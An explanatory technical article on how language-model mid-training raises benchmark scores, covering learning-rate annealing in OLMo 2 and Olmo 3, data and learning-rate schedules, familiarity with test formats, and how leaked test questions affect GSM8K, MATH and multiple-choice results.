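Walsh and colleagues annealed the pretrained OLMo 2 7B checkpoint separately on several mixtures of 50 billion tokens each. One was more of the pretraining mixture, so that run's score shows the effect of a falling learning rate without a change in the data mixture. The run also added a little more text, but that should hardly matter according to Tissue and colleagues' formula.

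The multiple-choice and written-answer columns below are averages over several tests. The last column covers the 200 GSM8K questions the team used for development.

| Data used for annealing | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU | GSM8K subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annealing | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, one classifier | 73.5 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 24.5 |
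| Filtered web, second classifier, strict | 73.5 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 30.5 |
| Filtered web, second classifier, looser | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web (looser) and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

The multiple-choice average rose by 6.1 points from the first row to the last, and 4.4 of those points came with the unchanged pretraining mixture. The unchanged mixture also accounted for 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained on MMLU, but only 1.3 of the 6.5 points gained on written answers and none of the gain on GSM8K.

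Scores on 200 questions are imprecise. If a model has a probability p of answering a random question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points when p is one half and 3.2 points when p is 0.285. The drop from 28.5 to 27.0 is three questions, so it could easily be chance. All three filtered-web scores are also within 4 points of the starting score, with no sign that better web pages help with GSM8K. The model trained on the mathematics mixture answered 47 more questions correctly than the original checkpoint, a gain of 23.5 points. That is about five times the standard error of the difference, which is 4.8 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the real error is probably smaller.

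About a quarter of the last mixture came from three existing collections of mathematical text. It also contained GSM8K's own training questions, but these made up only 0.003% of the tokens, and the two web mixtures from the second classifier contained the same share without any clear gain. Walsh and colleagues also removed most of the code to make room for the mathematics, so the added mathematics wasn't the only change, but removing code seems unlikely to improve arithmetic. A mixture with instruction data in place of the mathematics also raised the GSM8K score, to 46.0, which suggests that mathematical content was not the only thing that helped.

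A much shorter anneal, of 576 million tokens, had the opposite effect to annealing on the pretraining mixture. This microanneal, about a third of it synthetic mathematics and related data, raised the GSM8K score from 28.5 to 63.5 but MMLU by only 0.3 points. The mathematics included GSM8K training questions and variants of them, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about general ability. The result still shows that the GSM8K score can rise steeply without the long anneal that helped on multiple-choice tests.

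### What the before score leaves out

The OLMo 2 experiment probably understates the total contribution of a falling learning rate, because much of the fall happened before annealing began. The team used a cosine schedule designed to reach a tenth of the peak rate after 5 trillion tokens, but cut it off at 4 trillion. By the schedule's formula, the rate had dropped to 19% of its peak by then. If excess loss is proportional to the learning rate, as in the one-weight example, the scores measured before annealing already included about four fifths of the benefit. A model annealed directly from its peak rate should show a larger jump.

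In another experiment, Walsh and colleagues pretrained models with four peak learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 12 × 10⁻⁴, for 300 billion tokens, then lowered each rate to zero over another 50 billion. The models with higher rates had higher loss before the decay and improved more during it, and all four ended at almost the same loss. A large jump can therefore mean that the earlier checkpoint was noisy, and two models with different learning rate schedules can show different jumps even if they end up equally capable.

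It is also unclear how much of the learning-rate gain lasts through post-training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and those whose learning rate had never decayed did better after fine-tuning.

Gains from the data appear to persist more reliably after fine-tuning, although the evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM through the decay stage, one on pretraining data alone and one with added curated and instruction data, then fine-tuned both on 4 billion tokens. The added data raised the final MMLU score from 44.6 to 50.9 and the GSM8K score from 27.7 to 42.3. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it raised MMLU from 47.9 to 49.6 but lowered GSM8K from 34.2 to 31.8. Doubling the fine-tuning for the version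 without the added data left its MMLU score unchanged.

### Good data at a low learning rate

The gain from the data also depends on the learning rate. A document seen when the rate is near zero hardly changes the weights. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last tenth of the text accounts for only 1% of the sum of the learning rates. A developer who saves the best documents for the very end may therefore waste some of them.

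Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, using 1.5-billion-parameter models and 30 billion tokens of web text. They scored the pages for quality and fed them to the models either in random order or from worst to best. At a constant learning rate, the worst-to-best order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text. With a cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedule, most of that advantage disappeared, and it shrank further with longer or deeper decay. On a set of standard tests, the warmup-stable-decay models averaged 50.6 with random order and 50.3 with worst-to-best order.

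Luo and colleagues found two ways to recover the advantage. One was to stop the decay early. The best final learning rate was about a third of the peak for sorted pages, but close to zero for random order. The other was to keep the rate constant and average the weights of the last six checkpoints, which cancels much of the noise without making the steps smaller. With sorted pages, this raised the average test score to about 51.0.

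They then imitated mid-training by following a large set of ordinary pages with a smaller set of better ones. With random order within each set, which is the arrangement most like ordinary mid-training, the average score was 47.5 with a decaying learning rate and 47.7 with a constant rate and averaged weights, so the decay wasted very little. Sorting the pages as well raised the score to 48.7, but sorting only the better set did not help.

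The learning rate schedule can matter much more when the useful data are scarce and unlike the rest. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from a target subject such as mathematics. Confining the learning rate decay to the last 10% of training, instead of lowering the rate throughout, reduced the loss by the same amount as having 28 times as much mathematics data would have.

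The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, reports similar results. The developers tried the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the curated data scored highest, at 38.1. With the cosine schedule, adding the curated data slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that the model needed time to adjust to the new mixture and that the learning rate was by then too low.

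The best position for good data can even be well before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes how to find it by testing the finished model on its training batches in their original order. A low loss on a batch suggests that the model has retained it well. The researchers then trained new models, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. The best position was where the retention test had shown the lowest loss, which was just before the drop for a schedule with a sudden drop in the learning rate.

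### Mixing ordinary text back in

Kotha and Liang found that the web text developers keep in the mixture to prevent forgetting can also help the model learn the new subject. In their mid-training experiments, mixing web text into the final stage helped as much as having 1.85 times as much mathematics data, 1.53 times as much code or 2.06 times as much instruction data. The benefit was largest when the model had not been trained on the subject before. When they moved three quarters of the code to the earlier stage, more web text in the final stage no longer helped.

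One possible reason is timing. Kotha and Liang fixed the total number of steps, so diluting the target data meant starting to use it earlier, when the learning rate could be higher. Suppose mathematics makes up a tenth of a run and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. If all the mathematics comes in the last tenth, the average rate during that time is 5% of the starting value. If it makes up a quarter of the text over the last 40% of the run, the average rate is 20% of the starting value, so the same mathematics has four times as much total weight in the updates.

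*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes a direct test of this explanation. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, mixing web text with the mathematics lowered the final loss on mathematics, as Kotha and Liang had found. When the rate stayed constant, mixing raised that loss, and saving the mathematics for a final stage without web text worked best. The same reversal occurred in a 3-billion-parameter model of a different design.

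The researchers explain the reversal by extending the noisy one-weight model to many weights. Some weights matter only for mathematics, and only mathematical text can correct them. At a constant learning rate, the same amount of mathematical text moves these weights equally far whenever it appears, so it helps most at the end, when it can remove accumulated noise. If the rate falls steeply, mathematical text moves the weights less late in training, so some of it is more useful earlier.

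In all 19 comparisons, the best schedule kept the learning rate high after training on mathematics began and lowered it only near the end. The decay took up 10% to 40% of the time spent training on mathematics. The learning rate for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 fell throughout mid-training, so the models may have gained less from their data than they could have. But the experiments measured loss on mathematical text, and a lower loss does not guarantee a higher score on a test such as GSM8K.

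Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, measured test scores but varied the batch size instead of the learning rate. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, so enlarging it at the end works much like lowering the learning rate. A smaller batch gives noisier gradients but more steps from the same number of tokens. They therefore reduced the batch size when the curated data arrived, kept it small for a while, and raised it toward the end. With this schedule, a 15-billion-parameter model given 108 billion tokens of mid-training averaged 1.7 points higher over 14 tests than with warmup-stable-decay and 3.0 points higher than with a cosine schedule. They report a gain of 4.2 points on GSM8K, which is substantial for a change that needs no new data but much less than the 23.5 points that OLMo 2 gained with the mathematics mixture.

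## How much of the gain is familiarity with the test format?

Familiarity with the test format, rather than better ability, can explain most of the lead that newer models have on multiple-choice tests. Its share of the gain is harder to measure in mathematics, because text that shows a model how solutions are usually laid out also shows it how to solve problems.

### Losing the mark on a known answer

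A base model may be able to work out that water boils at 92 °C in Lena's hut at 2,400 metres and still be marked wrong because of how it answers. It may write its solution as a Python function, so the scoring program finds no final answer. Or it may write "The answer is 92" and then continue with a new problem about a hut at 1,500 metres, as an exam paper would. A program that takes the last number in the output then records 95, the answer to the second problem. If the question has the options A. 88, B. 92, C. 96 and D. 108, the model may rate "92" as the most likely temperature but still rate the letter A above the letter B.

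The solved problems in a GSM8K prompt show the model what to do, so they should prevent many of these failures. Some remain even when the layout is sensible, because the scoring program must recognize a correct answer in whatever notation the model uses. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that unreliable pattern matching of mathematical notation changed scores by up to 10.8%.

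Ettinger and colleagues left chat markers out of Olmo 3's instruction data because the markers sharply lowered benchmark scores. They ran microanneals on the Tülu 3 examples with and without the markers. Adding the markers lowered the GSM8K score from 49.43 to 0 and the score on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a short program does, from 32.89 to 18.91. The markers were tokens that hadn't appeared in pretraining, and the scores fell mostly because the scoring program couldn't parse answers that contained them. When the team kept the chat layout but spelled out the markers in ordinary text, the model scored 46.02 on GSM8K and 29.65 on CruxEval.

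A model that could solve about half of the problems therefore scored zero. This shows that a bad format can ruin a score, but not that a good format causes the usual gain from mid-training. A pretrained checkpoint was never trained on the markers, so it has no such habit to lose.

### The same problems as code and as prose

A better comparison comes from OLMo 2. TinyGSM is a collection of 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python. Walsh and colleagues kept the programs that ran and that did nothing except assign values to variables, then wrote each variable's value beside its line. An invented example for Lena's hut would look like this:

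```python
altitude = 2400
drop = altitude / 300        # 8
boiling_point = 100 - drop   # 92
```

They also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, rewrite the annotated programs in words:

> Water boils 1 °C lower for every 300 metres of height. The hut stands at 2,400 metres, and 2,400 / 300 = 8, so her water boils 8 °C lower than at sea level. 100 − 8 = 92. The answer is 92.

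The team ran microanneals on both versions and tested the resulting models on the 200 GSM8K development questions and on MMLU. The token counts below include the web text, which as usual makes up half of each mix.

| Mathematics in the microanneal | Total tokens | GSM8K subset | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No microanneal | none | 28.5 | 59.8 |
| TinyGSM as annotated code | 3.17 billion | 25.0 | 60.4 |
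| TinyGSM as prose | 6.40 billion | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| TinyGSM as prose, two copies | 12.6 billion | 70.0 | 62.1 |

Walsh and colleagues say that the code version made the model worse, but the drop is seven questions, less than one standard error, so a safer conclusion is that the code had no detectable effect. The model trained on prose solved 81 more questions than the model trained on code, although the problems came from the same collection and both versions included the intermediate results.

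Layout is an obvious explanation, since the examples in a GSM8K prompt are in prose and the model had been trained on programs. But the rewriting changed more than the layout. The prose includes the reason for dividing 2,400 by 300, which a reader of the program has to infer, and some of that explanation came from the chat model. Only about 2% of OLMo 2's pretraining text was code, so the model may also have learned less from programs. The prose version was longer too, at about 3.1 billion tokens of mathematics compared with 1.7 billion, but length probably explains little of the difference, since a second copy added only 4.5 points.

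Giving the code-trained model solved examples in Python and running the programs it writes could separate the effect of layout from that of reasoning. If the model then solved about as many problems as the prose-trained model, it would have had the ability all along. Without such a test, the 40-point difference is an upper limit on layout's contribution, which could be much smaller.

The short OLMo 2 microanneal that reached 63.5 used only about 200 million tokens of mathematics, and using two or four copies of them raised the score slightly, to 66.0 and 65.0. A gain that comes so quickly and then levels off could well come from learning a convention, though repeating the same problems also adds little that is new. But part of that mathematics was 11 million tokens of bare calculations such as "77 * 14 = 1078", and Walsh and colleagues found that these greatly reduced the mistakes within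 individual steps of a solution, which is a narrow gain in ability.

### Instruction data without mathematics

Walsh and colleagues' mixture with instruction data instead of mathematics was about three quarters filtered web pages, 8.8% Flan and 0.7% Stack Exchange questions and answers, with most of the rest from academic papers. It left out the small share of GSM8K training questions that the web mixture included. The model trained on it still scored 46.0 on the GSM8K subset, compared with 28.5 for the web mixture. The difference of 35 questions is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

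The model did better in mathematics after practicing question answering without studying any mathematics, which suggests format familiarity, but its other scores make that explanation less convincing. Compared with the web mixture, the average for written answers rose by only 0.3 points, MMLU fell by 0.1 and the multiple-choice average fell by 1.0. General practice with questions and answers should have helped on some of those tests too, unless the model was already familiar with their formats.

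Flan was made from older tests, so it may also have contained problems like those in GSM8K. Walsh and colleagues removed any Flan document in which at least a tenth of the word sequences matched an item from their tests, including those tests' training questions. This filter catches copied wording but not an arithmetic problem that merely resembles one in GSM8K. It also missed a good deal of copied material. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training data with a stricter tool, much of the benchmark overlap they found was in existing collections such as Flan, which they had reused from OLMo 2. For DROP alone, they removed over 60,000 training examples from Flan and similar sources. Some of the rise to 46.0 may therefore come from practice at word problems.

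A mixture with both instruction data and mathematics scored 46.5, while one with mathematics but no instruction data scored 52.0. The share of mathematics was almost the same in both mixtures, at 24% and 26%. If the instruction data had supplied only the format and the mathematics only the skill, the two together should have done better than either alone. The three scores are within about one standard error of each other, so the two kinds of data seem to provide much the same help on this test. That help could be familiarity with the format or practice in working through a problem in steps.

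The Olmo 3 trial without instruction data and reasoning traces can't show how much of the gain is familiarity with the test format either, because the team removed both at once. The average over all composites fell from 50.7 to 48.8. The score for filling gaps in code fell by 2.7 points, although that task looks nothing like question and answer. That drop might reflect a broader benefit, but the same score also rose and fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points between rounds of trial mixtures.

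### Choosing a letter

Researchers can remove the format of a multiple-choice test and keep the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, which compares 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding instruction data or choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores. They distinguish this from contamination and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Most of the mid-training described so far fits their definition.

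Few developers disclose their data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models by date. From late 2023, technical reports began to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining or rewriting documents as questions and answers. The researchers therefore compared models trained before and after November 2023, using a formula that allows for differences in computing power:

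accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

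Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested the same models without letters. In this "cloze" method, the prompt doesn't list the options. The testing software puts each possible answer after the question and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. For Lena's hut, it would compare the probabilities of "88", "92", "96" and "108" as continuations. Testers normally use letters for MMLU and the cloze method for ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). The researchers tried both methods on all three tests. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in points.

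| Test | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The questions and correct answers are the same in every column, so the newer models had learned to pick answer letters and did not necessarily know more. Leaked questions can't easily explain the pattern, because a model that had memorized the answers should also do well on the cloze version. The result makes it more likely that much of OLMo 2 1B's large gain on MMLU came from learning to pick letters.

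### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it, and the last column of the table shows the results. For multiple choice, they used about 100,000 questions, or 30 million tokens, from tests other than MMLU. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, or 200 million tokens. They trained for three epochs. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, and the gap on GSM8K fell from 19.1 points to 0.5.

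As a check, they tried to create the gap on purpose by tuning copies of the older models for a single pass and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they then tuned both groups, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

The MMLU and GSM8K results support different conclusions. On MMLU, tuning on questions from other tests had the same effect as removing the answer letters, and both results point to the format. GSM8K has no answer letters, so the same check isn't possible there. A model that studies 600,000 solved problems may learn the layout of an answer, how to set out its working, and some arithmetic. Part of the tuning data came from MetaMath, and OLMo 2's mid-training mixture includes a filtered portion of the same collection, so the tuning itself resembles a small mid-training run.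 The equal scores after tuning mean that older models could catch up with newer ones with a little extra training, but they don't show how much of the newer models' lead came from familiarity with the format. The section on new abilities discusses how mid-trained models compare after equal tuning.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately on the training questions of each of 24 tests, which made 1,464 tuned models. They then measured how similarly different tests rank the models, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two tests on average ordered 76% of model pairs the same way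 before tuning and 88% after it. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Much of the disagreement between tests thus came from unequal preparation. A model could be ahead on one test and behind on a similar one because its developers had trained it on data like the first. Among base models, the ranking by loss on ordinary text before tuning also agreed well with the test rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that pretraining largely determines which models can do well, and that task data affect how much of that ability shows up on a test before tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues gave the models no solved examples in the prompt, which probably made unfamiliar formats matter more than in a standard GSM8K test. Rankings also don't measure the size of the differences in score.

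### A better opening word

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any improvement it brings must come from ability the model already had. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports large improvements of this kind from a few opening tokens. In one experiment, the researchers prompted Qwen3-14B-Base to box its final answer, and compared its normal solutions with solutions that opened with the cue "Alright,". The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). MATH-500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems. AMC, AIME and OlympiadBench contain harder competition problems.

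| Test | pass@1, no cue | pass@1, cue | pass@16, no cue | pass@16, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 94.7 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 93.6 | 96.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 83.8 | 92.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.3 | 51.4 | 68.4 | 72.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 37.9 | 61.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 24.9 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.3 | 82.6 | 97.5 | 97.8 |

The cue removed 52% of the errors on MATH-500 and 66% on GSM8K. Mid-training removed between 52% and 60% of the GSM8K errors of the three larger OLMo 2 models. Without the cue, Qwen3 already solved nearly every GSM8K problem in at least one of 16 attempts, and the cue made it succeed more consistently.

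Format familiarity in the narrow sense is a poor explanation for these gains. The prompt asked for a boxed answer with or without the cue, and a neater layout is unlikely to raise the AIME 2024 score for 16 attempts by 24 points. More likely, many worked solutions in the training data begin with "Alright,", and starting that way makes the model continue with the same kind of careful reasoning. The cues differ between models, as one would expect if they depend on the training data. For SmolLM3-3B-Base, the researchers used a blank line followed by "The", and for a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning, a blank line followed by "Okay". A cue for mathematics can also lower scores on other tasks, as it did on HumanEval.

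If one word can bring out this much ability, mid-training on reasoning traces could raise scores partly by making such openings more common. But Qwen3's developers had already trained it on trillions of tokens rich in reasoning and synthetic data, and the model may have acquired the ability then. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can do more than its score suggests, but not that it had the ability before training on the curated data.

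Work on reinforcement learning supports the idea that the beginning of a solution matters most. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* optimized only the opening of each solution, for example its first 32 tokens, and let the unchanged model write the rest. Math accuracy rose significantly, which the paper takes as evidence that some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from favoring a better strategy. Ettinger and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Liu and colleagues, in which correcting the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did.

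*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model word by word. About 8% of the words accounted for most of the gap, and these tended to come very early, where the model sets its approach to the problem. This is weaker evidence of hidden ability than the cue experiment, because a correction from a stronger model may contain the key idea, while a fixed opening such as "Alright," carries no information about the problem.

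Many recent base models also need little help with the format. According to *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 scored 6% to 7% higher than their instruction-tuned versions when asked to reason step by step without solved examples. They could hardly have done so without producing answers in a format the scoring program accepted.

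### Facts that surface in one format first

Results from Olmo 3 suggest that a model's knowledge and its familiarity with a format are not separate, so a model that has learned to answer by choosing a letter may not be able to do so for every fact it knows. In a microanneal, multiple-choice items made from Reddit threads raised scores on multiple-choice science questions from 78.1 to 80.7, in addition to the gain on MMLU, but lowered the average for written answers from 53.4 to 52.5. If the items had taught the model facts that it could use in any format, the written answers should have improved too.

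*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracks 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play, through the training of Olmo 3. It tests the 7-billion-parameter model on each fact at 105 checkpoints, in six formats that include open questions, sentences with a gap, multiple choice, and true-or-false statements. Each kind of question has ten wordings.

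Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as available in a format once the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6, and the model as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it. If the model stored each fact in one place for use in every format, a fact should become available in a new format as soon as it is available in some other format and the model is competent in the new one. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact was not available by then. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

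The exact percentage depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered the figure for the larger model to 33.5%, though with fewer cases to test. A fact can also narrowly miss the threshold without being absent. Still, general unfamiliarity with the format can't be the explanation, because the model already used that format successfully for many other facts.

The researchers found a similar separation inside OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 2. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of model components needed only for that combination. When they switched off such a set for facts about official languages in OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on the chosen fact and format fell by 29% to 89% of its original value. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

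Facts that the model could first produce in its own words generally became available in other formats too, but facts that it could first recognize among options often did not carry over to written answers. This matches the effect of the Reddit items. It also means that practice with one kind of question can make a fact the model has already learned usable in that kind of question, which is more than teaching a format but less than teaching a new fact. Only two of the 105 checkpoints came from mid-training and the long-text stage, so the study can't show how often this happens during mid-training itself.

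## How much of the gain comes from test questions in the training data?

Exact copies of test questions probably explain little of the gain from mid-training, at least in models whose data are public. Olmo 3 7B gained 29 points on MATH from data that its developers had searched for copied questions. An unfiltered version of the data contained all of GSM8K, but training on it did not improve the GSM8K score. Reworded questions and close variants are harder to rule out because the usual filters miss most of them.

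### Copies, paraphrases and practice problems

Many benchmarks have a test set for scoring models and a training set of similar questions. Overlap between a model's training data and either set can raise its score. In the invented examples below, the test set has a question about Lena's hut and the training set has one about Omar's tent.

| Kind of overlap | Text in the model's training data |
|---|---|
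| Exact test question | Lena's hut stands at 2,400 metres. At what temperature does her water boil? 92 °C. |
| Paraphrased test question | Lena is staying 2,400 metres up. How hot is her water when it boils? 92 °C. |
| Paraphrased training question | Omar is camping 1,500 metres up. How hot is his water when it boils? 95 °C. |
| New question modelled on a training question | Priya's tent stands at 2,700 metres. At what temperature does her water boil? 91 °C. |
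| Exact training question | Omar's tent stands at 1,500 metres. At what temperature does his water boil? 95 °C. |

A model that remembers either of the first two rows can answer Lena's question without doing any arithmetic. The other rows don't contain her answer, so the model has to apply what it learned from them. Only the first two rows are contamination. Using a benchmark's training set is legitimate, since its authors published it for that purpose.

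Developers now use all three kinds of practice material. OLMo 2's mid-training data included GSM8K training questions, both in their original form and with changed numbers. Olmo 3's TinyMATH contains about 750,000 new problems modelled on MATH training questions. For Soofi S, Droste and colleagues paraphrased the training sets of 25 benchmarks in English and German, producing 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the mid-training mixture.

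Microanneals by Ettinger and colleagues suggest that such data raise scores more on the benchmark they came from than on others. The table shows how much each source raised the two mathematics scores over the checkpoint before annealing.

| Source | Origin | MATH gain | GSM8K gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's mathematics | Mostly synthetic, aimed at GSM8K | 10.4 | 38.2 |
| TinyMATH | MATH training questions | 13.2 | 13.9 |
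| CraneMath | Rewritten web pages | 18.5 | 27.4 |
| MegaMatt | Rewritten web pages | 8.0 | 13.0 |

With the two web sources, GSM8K scores rose about one and a half times as much as MATH scores. With OLMo 2's data they rose nearly four times as much, and with TinyMATH the two gains were almost equal. But CraneMath, which wasn't built from MATH questions, raised MATH scores more than TinyMATH did. Although CraneMath has about five times as many tokens, its result shows that a large gain on MATH doesn't require data derived from the benchmark.

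Practice material can also include test questions by accident, as it did for the Soofi S model. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, has no training set. Its questions are in a single file labeled "train" by default, and Droste and colleagues' software chose files by their labels, so it paraphrased the test questions and added the paraphrases to the mid-training data. Outsiders noticed when they examined the published data set shortly after the model's release.

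The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during mid-training. It rose gradually, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the data, and some other scores rose at least as much, so the team had seen nothing suspicious. They have since withdrawn the GPQA results. Without a second run on clean data, nobody can say how many of the 11 points came from the leak. The same error put three other benchmarks into the training data, but the team had not used those for testing. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), which describes the Marin project's newest data pipeline, warns of the same problem.

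### Why a late leak matters more

Models forget much of their training data, so a leaked question has less effect if a lot of training follows it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by adding questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks to the training data of small models and holding out other questions for comparison. They inserted the questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training on text without them. After another 100 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the leaked questions than on the held-out ones, even when the leaked questions had appeared 144 times.

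They repeated the experiment with an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. Training on four copies of each test question raised its scores by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary pretraining removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a feature of the optimizer that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of η and a weight-decay setting of d, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηd. The share of an earlier update that survives this shrinking is therefore about

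exp(−d × sum of all later learning rates)

Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than the formula predicts, so it gives an upper limit on how much of an update remains. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the learning rates in mid-training add up to about 5. If d is 0.1, a common value, up to 61% of an update from the start of mid-training remains at the end of the stage, and up to 88% of one from the middle. For an update from the start of pretraining, the limit is less than one in a million. A leak in the last few steps of mid-training would also have little effect, because the learning rate is then close to zero.

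Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search for leaks on mid-training and the long-text stage, citing evidence from Bordt and colleagues and from Magar and Schwartz (2022) that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. However, Bordt and colleagues also found that the effect was largest for questions that recurred throughout training, rather than for those that came at the end. A model may therefore remember a popular test question that appears on many web pages even if the mid-training data doesn't include it.

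### How many copies it takes

Bordt and colleagues also varied the number of copies and the size of the model. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and scattered the copies at random through the text. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

| Parameters | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
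| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by more than 15. Training on more clean text shrank the gain. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points after 40 tokens per parameter, but made no detectable difference after 300.

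It takes more copies of a test to raise scores when the questions require written answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including solutions, to the pretraining data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Up to 10 copies hardly changed the scores. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and with the most copies they reached the maximum. Larger models again gained more from the same number of copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all training tokens, far more than an accidental leak is likely to contribute.

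These models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, even the most contaminated 344-million-parameter model solved at most 0.04% of them, no more than the clean model. Models this small can barely solve any MATH problems, so the experiment can't show whether a capable model would learn something useful from the same leaked problems.

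Written answers are harder to memorize because the model has to get a long run of tokens right. If it gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole solution 37% of the time. For 400 tokens, the figure is 2%. In a multiple-choice test, it only has to prefer the right option to a few others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a contaminated model usually becomes surer as it goes along. They fitted the loss on the t-th token of a solution with

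loss(t) = E + A·t^(−α)

The probability of reciting the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, the sum keeps growing with length, and long solutions become practically impossible to recite. If E is near zero and α is greater than 1, the sum levels off, so the probability levels off above zero even for very long solutions. The models reached that state only with heavy contamination.

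Random sampling disrupts recitation further. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 0 to 1, scores at 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40, while the scores of clean or lightly contaminated models fell by only about half. Memorized solutions should therefore raise scores less when testers sample several answers to each problem, as the Olmo 3 team did, than when they always take the most likely token.

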